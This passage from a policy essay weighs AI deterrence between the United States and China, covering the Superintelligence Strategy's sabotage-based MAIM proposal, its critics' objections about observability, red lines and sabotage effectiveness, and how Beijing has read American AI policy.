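In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains why it is hard to see a rival's progress. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm is much harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1 model, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. A country could also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. Each side would know that the other could make this mistake, which gives both a reason to strike first.

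Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls the problem "threshold observability" and lists it among the limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons.

MIRI adds that the Strategy's solution is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects anyway, since that is their job. The agencies will probably find the projects, given the size of the buildings, but satellite photographs don't show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to design the next model.

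Deciding where to draw the line is just as hard, because AI takes over research gradually. A state could approach a full intelligence recursion in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line drawn at "AGI" would be too vague, but they think a full recursion would be clear enough. They also think that if all other communication failed, a rival would learn from early sabotage that it had crossed a line.

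This last idea is hard to reconcile with Superintelligence Strategy's claim that MAIM can work without the victim knowing who was responsible. Anonymous sabotage may discourage investment, but it can't warn a victim that thinks its training run failed because of a software bug. A state that wanted to give a warning would have to be open about the attack, which would make retaliation more likely.

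Sabotage also might not stop a rival's AI development. Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of those it could have. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued developing AI more slowly. He acknowledges that the sample is limited.

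The RAND response also argued that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja fall back on the claim that deterrence would be useful even if it only slowed the race. Abecassis's exercises fit that weaker claim fairly well.

The critics have the more convincing case against the stronger claim, that the threat would reliably prevent a bid for superintelligence. If they are right, Washington gave up little by leaving deterrence out of its plan. But the critics don't conclude that nothing is needed.

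MIRI wants red lines much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the data centers that concentrate them, because outsiders can monitor both. Such red lines would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI and clash with the Strategy's plans for competition, since a rival could threaten to stop a new chip plant in Arizona.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centers and the rest of society against attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to discourage conflict. Mueller also co-wrote RAND's 2025 response.

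Washington's record looks better by Mazarr's standards than by those of Hendrycks and colleagues. They consider fortified data centers a provocation, while he considers them part of the solution because an attacker gains less from hitting them. Washington has also invested heavily, and it has at least planned to gather intelligence on foreign projects and protect military data centers. But it doesn't appear to have promised not to attack Chinese AI projects, and the other measures aren't reassuring without that promise.

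### Whether a big lead would be enough

The administration hasn't published a theory of how AI deterrence works. Trump said on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). One could defend his position by arguing that nobody attacks a country that is far enough ahead.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar policy, in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden those projects, and make its progress difficult to follow. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements on red lines and escalation. It would also keep open the possibility of an outright American victory.

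Ordinary deterrence already protects American AI from the most violent kinds of sabotage, even though the Action Plan never mentions it. A Chinese missile strike on a data center in Texas would be an attack on American soil, and Beijing has known for decades that such an attack could lead to nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review also allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. But a nuclear threat is much less believable against a hacker who quietly spoils a training run, and it doesn't stop China from starting its own intelligence recursion.

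Timing is also a problem. Mazarr thinks a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack, so a completed lead might well deter one. But a rival that sees the lead growing also knows it is running out of time to strike. An American lead of a few months may be large enough to worry Beijing but too small to protect against an attack.

China could also copy American capabilities it can't build itself. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of leading American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article says stealing model weights is arguably a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. On that view, copying is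 a safer option for China than attacking a data center, and better American security would make copying harder. Protecting a lead can therefore make an attack more tempting, though that isn't a reason to leave weights unguarded, because terrorists could steal them too.

### How Beijing has read American policy

Most Chinese commentary treats American policy as an attempt to control a market and hold China back. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai found no easing of technology competition in the Action Plan, and concluded that Washington wanted the whole world to adopt American AI systems, hardware and standards. That is a fair summary of the plan's export program, but not how someone would describe a bid for weapons that could overcome China's nuclear deterrent.

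Accounts of China's response to the Action Plan do not suggest panic. Beijing responded with its own plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI three days after the White House published the Action Plan, according to Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025). Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* found that the Chinese document opposes American hegemony but the two countries' strategies are strikingly similar in practice. Sun's *China's quest for AI self-reliance undeterred by Trump's new action plan* describes the core of American policy toward China as unchanged and cites an estimate that Chinese firms could hold 55% of their domestic market by 2027.

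Chinese officials continued to complain in 2026. In June, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). In September, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". The ministry was referring to an industry, although the word "monopoly" resembles the Strategy's language. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", though he was speaking for himself, not the White House.

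Victor Gao came closest to the reaction that the first premise predicts. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he said at a conference in Malaysia, as quoted in *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao is vice-president of a Chinese think tank, so this wasn't an official warning. He also suggested challenging American dominance with open-source AI, a much milder response than sabotage.

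Mazarr finds that, according to most reports on official Chinese perceptions, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching and consider the spread of AI through the economy as important as having the best model. His essay seems to predate the Hugging Face attack, which may have changed some minds.

Beijing has let in only small numbers of H200 chips, which suggests the same thing. A government that expected an American superintelligence within a couple of years would presumably want every good chip it could get. Even if Beijing is holding out for better chips, it is assuming that it has time to wait.

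One reason not to rely on this too much is that a government planning covert sabotage wouldn't advertise it. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, also argues that China's calls for cooperation may be tactics, because China knows it is behind and gains when everyone else slows down. Still, deterrence requires telling the other side what you will do, and China doesn't appear to have made any public threat against American AI projects.

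The record therefore shows that Chinese officials have noticed the American drive for dominance and resent it. That they see it as a threat to China's survival, and would act on that belief, is still conjecture. Several things could change the picture:

| What to watch | Would support the Strategy's authors | Would support their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese official statements | A warning about automated AI research in particular | Complaints that stay on chips, markets and standards |
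| Chinese chip imports | Beijing suddenly admits every advanced chip it can get | Beijing keeps protecting Huawei |
| Hacking of AI companies | Good evidence that a state damaged a training run to slow it down | Continued theft and copying, with no damage |
| The next serious accident | One government mistakes it for an attack and retaliates | Both governments treat it as an accident |

### Whether the pillars can be separated

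Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would work but endorse the Strategy's aims on competitiveness and nonproliferation, so it is coherent to accept those two pillars without the third. Most of the competitive measures, such as visas for machine learning researchers and American factories for drone motors, would do about as much good without a deterrence policy.

Very large data centers and strong protection for the models inside them are harder to separate from deterrence, because their effect on American safety depends partly on what China thinks they are for. If premise one is right, building and fortifying these data centers without explaining their purpose adds to the danger, and the Strategy has a good case against adopting only the competitive proposals. Chinese statements so far make that case look weaker than the Strategy assumed, at least for now.

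Leaving out nonproliferation is harder to defend than leaving out deterrence. Terrorists could use a stolen model however Beijing interprets the Action Plan, and the model would be just as dangerous if every objection to MAIM were correct. The case for rules for companies that lose control of their agents doesn't depend on MAIM either.

The easiest parts of deterrence to adopt are useful whoever is right about MAIM. Prompt notice of an accident helps whether China is close to striking or only wants to know why someone has broken into its computers. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in September what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing's side if Washington also kept restricting China's access to computing power. An incident notice is one possible answer, since either country can send one without selling the other chips.
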